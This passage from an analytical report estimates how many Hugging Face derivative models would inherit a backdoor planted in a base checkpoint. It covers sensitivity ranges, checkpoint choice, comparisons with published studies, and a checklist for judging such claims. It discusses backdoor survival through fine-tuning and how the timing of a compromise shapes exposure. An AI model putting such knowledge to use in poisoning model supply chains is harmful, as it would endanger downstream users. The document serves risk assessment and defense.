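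| Generation factor | 1.0 | 3.4 | 422 to 1,434 | 3.4 |
| Survival share | 20% | 95% | 179 to 850 | 4.8 |
| Exposed share | 12% | 100% | 129 to 1,074 | 8.3 |

The high missing-link factor comes from the alternative estimate for the whole Hub. The high generation factor comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which has at least 2.4 indirect derivatives for each direct one. The exposed share is 12% in the earlier example of a base altered in week 30, and 100% if the compromise happened before release.

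Exposure changes the estimate most over these ranges, followed by survival. Both are assumptions, while the two factors with smaller effects start from measurements. Better documentation of parent models would therefore improve the estimate less than knowing when the compromise happened and how well the backdoor survives ordinary training.

Other ranges could change the order. Survival has no firm lower limit, since ordinary fine-tuning almost completely disabled BadNet. Exposure can also approach zero if an attacker alters a base model that has few adapters and no longer attracts new derivatives.

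Setting all four inputs to their low values gives 24 affected models, and setting them all to their high values gives about 6,100. All four are unlikely to err in the same direction, but the evidence is far too weak to support a figure as precise as 537.

### Changing the checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint makes a much larger difference than any of these inputs. The first step of the calculation is enough to show this:

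| Checkpoint | Declared direct derivatives | After correcting for missing links |
|---|---|---|
| Invented base | 1,000 | 1,406 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,497 | about 45,700 |
| Average flagged model | 419 / 16,977 ≈ 0.025 | about 0.035 |

The average flagged model has one derivative for every 29 such models, even after the correction. Qwen1.5-0.5B has about 1.3 million times as many.

This comparison sets an extreme case against an average, but comparing only the large trees leads to the same conclusion. The 117 largest trees in Chen and colleagues' data range from just over 1,000 models to 32,554, a factor of more than 30, which is still wider than the range for any input in the sensitivity table. A claim about the reach of "a compromised model" is therefore almost meaningless unless it names the model.

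The Qwen1.5-0.5B calculation shows why average factors shouldn't replace data on the actual tree. A generation factor of 1.27 would add about 12,300 later descendants, but the recorded tree has only 56. The correction for missing links may also be too large. If a script created most of the derivatives, it probably filled in the parent's name every time, and the true number would be much closer to 32,497 than to 45,700.

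Timing has an equally large effect on this tree. A backdoor present at release would have exposed all 32,553 recorded derivatives. In March 2025 the tree was hardly growing, so a backdoor added then would have exposed mainly existing adapters. Chen and colleagues class 46% of the tree as quantizations and 52% as fine-tunes or adapters. The number of models exposed would range from close to zero, if that 52% were all fine-tunes, to about 17,000, if they were all unpinned adapters.

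### Published figures to compare with the estimate

None of the studies described here gives an expected number of affected derivatives for a specific base model. Chen and colleagues leave modeling how risks spread through the graph to future work. They also suggest a "criticality score" that would combine a model's position in the graph with possible changes in risk, which would be similar to the formula used here.

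In their review of earlier work, they write that if a new base contains a backdoor, "every descendant inherits that risk". Treating this as a count of affected models means setting both *e* and *p* to 1 for the whole tree. For the invented base, that would give 1,790 affected models, more than three times the middle estimate. This figure is a reasonable upper limit for a compromise at release, but not an expected value.

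Their tests on real models give some support for using the same survival pattern across several generations. Besides the 105 direct links, they tested six longer chains, and the patterns from single links held in most cases. But those tests measured ordinary weaknesses, and in the SMOKE experiments, changing only the order of the steps could make a large difference.

Nguyen and colleagues report the closest figure to an observed inheritance rate. Of the 419 children of flagged models, scanners had flagged 43, or 10%. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so the 16,977 flagged models are at most about 1.2% of those it has scanned. Children of flagged models are therefore several times as likely to be flagged as the average scanned model.

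Using 10% as the survival share would reduce the example's 895 exposed models to about 90 affected ones. There is little reason to use that rate, since a scanner can flag a child merely because its maker saved the weights in the same file format as the parent. The rate could also be too low, because scanners had not checked most of the fine-tunes of distilbert-student. The number of flagged children is uncertain too. Nguyen and colleagues also report 57 flagged models with a flagged parent, and the two counts should match if they use the same definition of a parent.

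### A checklist for judging an estimate

The following questions apply to any published claim about the reach of a compromised checkpoint:

- When did the researchers collect the data, and did they collect all of it? The Hub's lists return at most 1,000 models at a time, so Laufer and colleagues had to request page after page. Anyone who stopped at the first page would miss most of a large tree.
- Does the total include only direct derivatives or all descendants? For granite-3.1 the two figures are 18 and 146. A total for a publisher's whole model family gives neither figure for a single checkpoint.
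- Are adapters counted separately? If not, the estimate may treat too many or too few of them as exposed.
- What makes a derivative exposed? An estimate based on the version of the weights that each maker used is better than one based on upload dates, and a parent's name with no date or revision is weaker still.
- What attack success rate counts as a working backdoor? The estimate should give a threshold and say how many derivatives pass it, not just an average rate.
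- How many accounts uploaded the derivatives? The estimate should report the number of accounts alongside the number of models, in case a few accounts uploaded most of them.
- Did anyone find the applications, or did someone infer them from downloads? A list of named Spaces or code repositories is evidence of use, though incomplete. Dividing downloads by an assumed number per application produces a guess.
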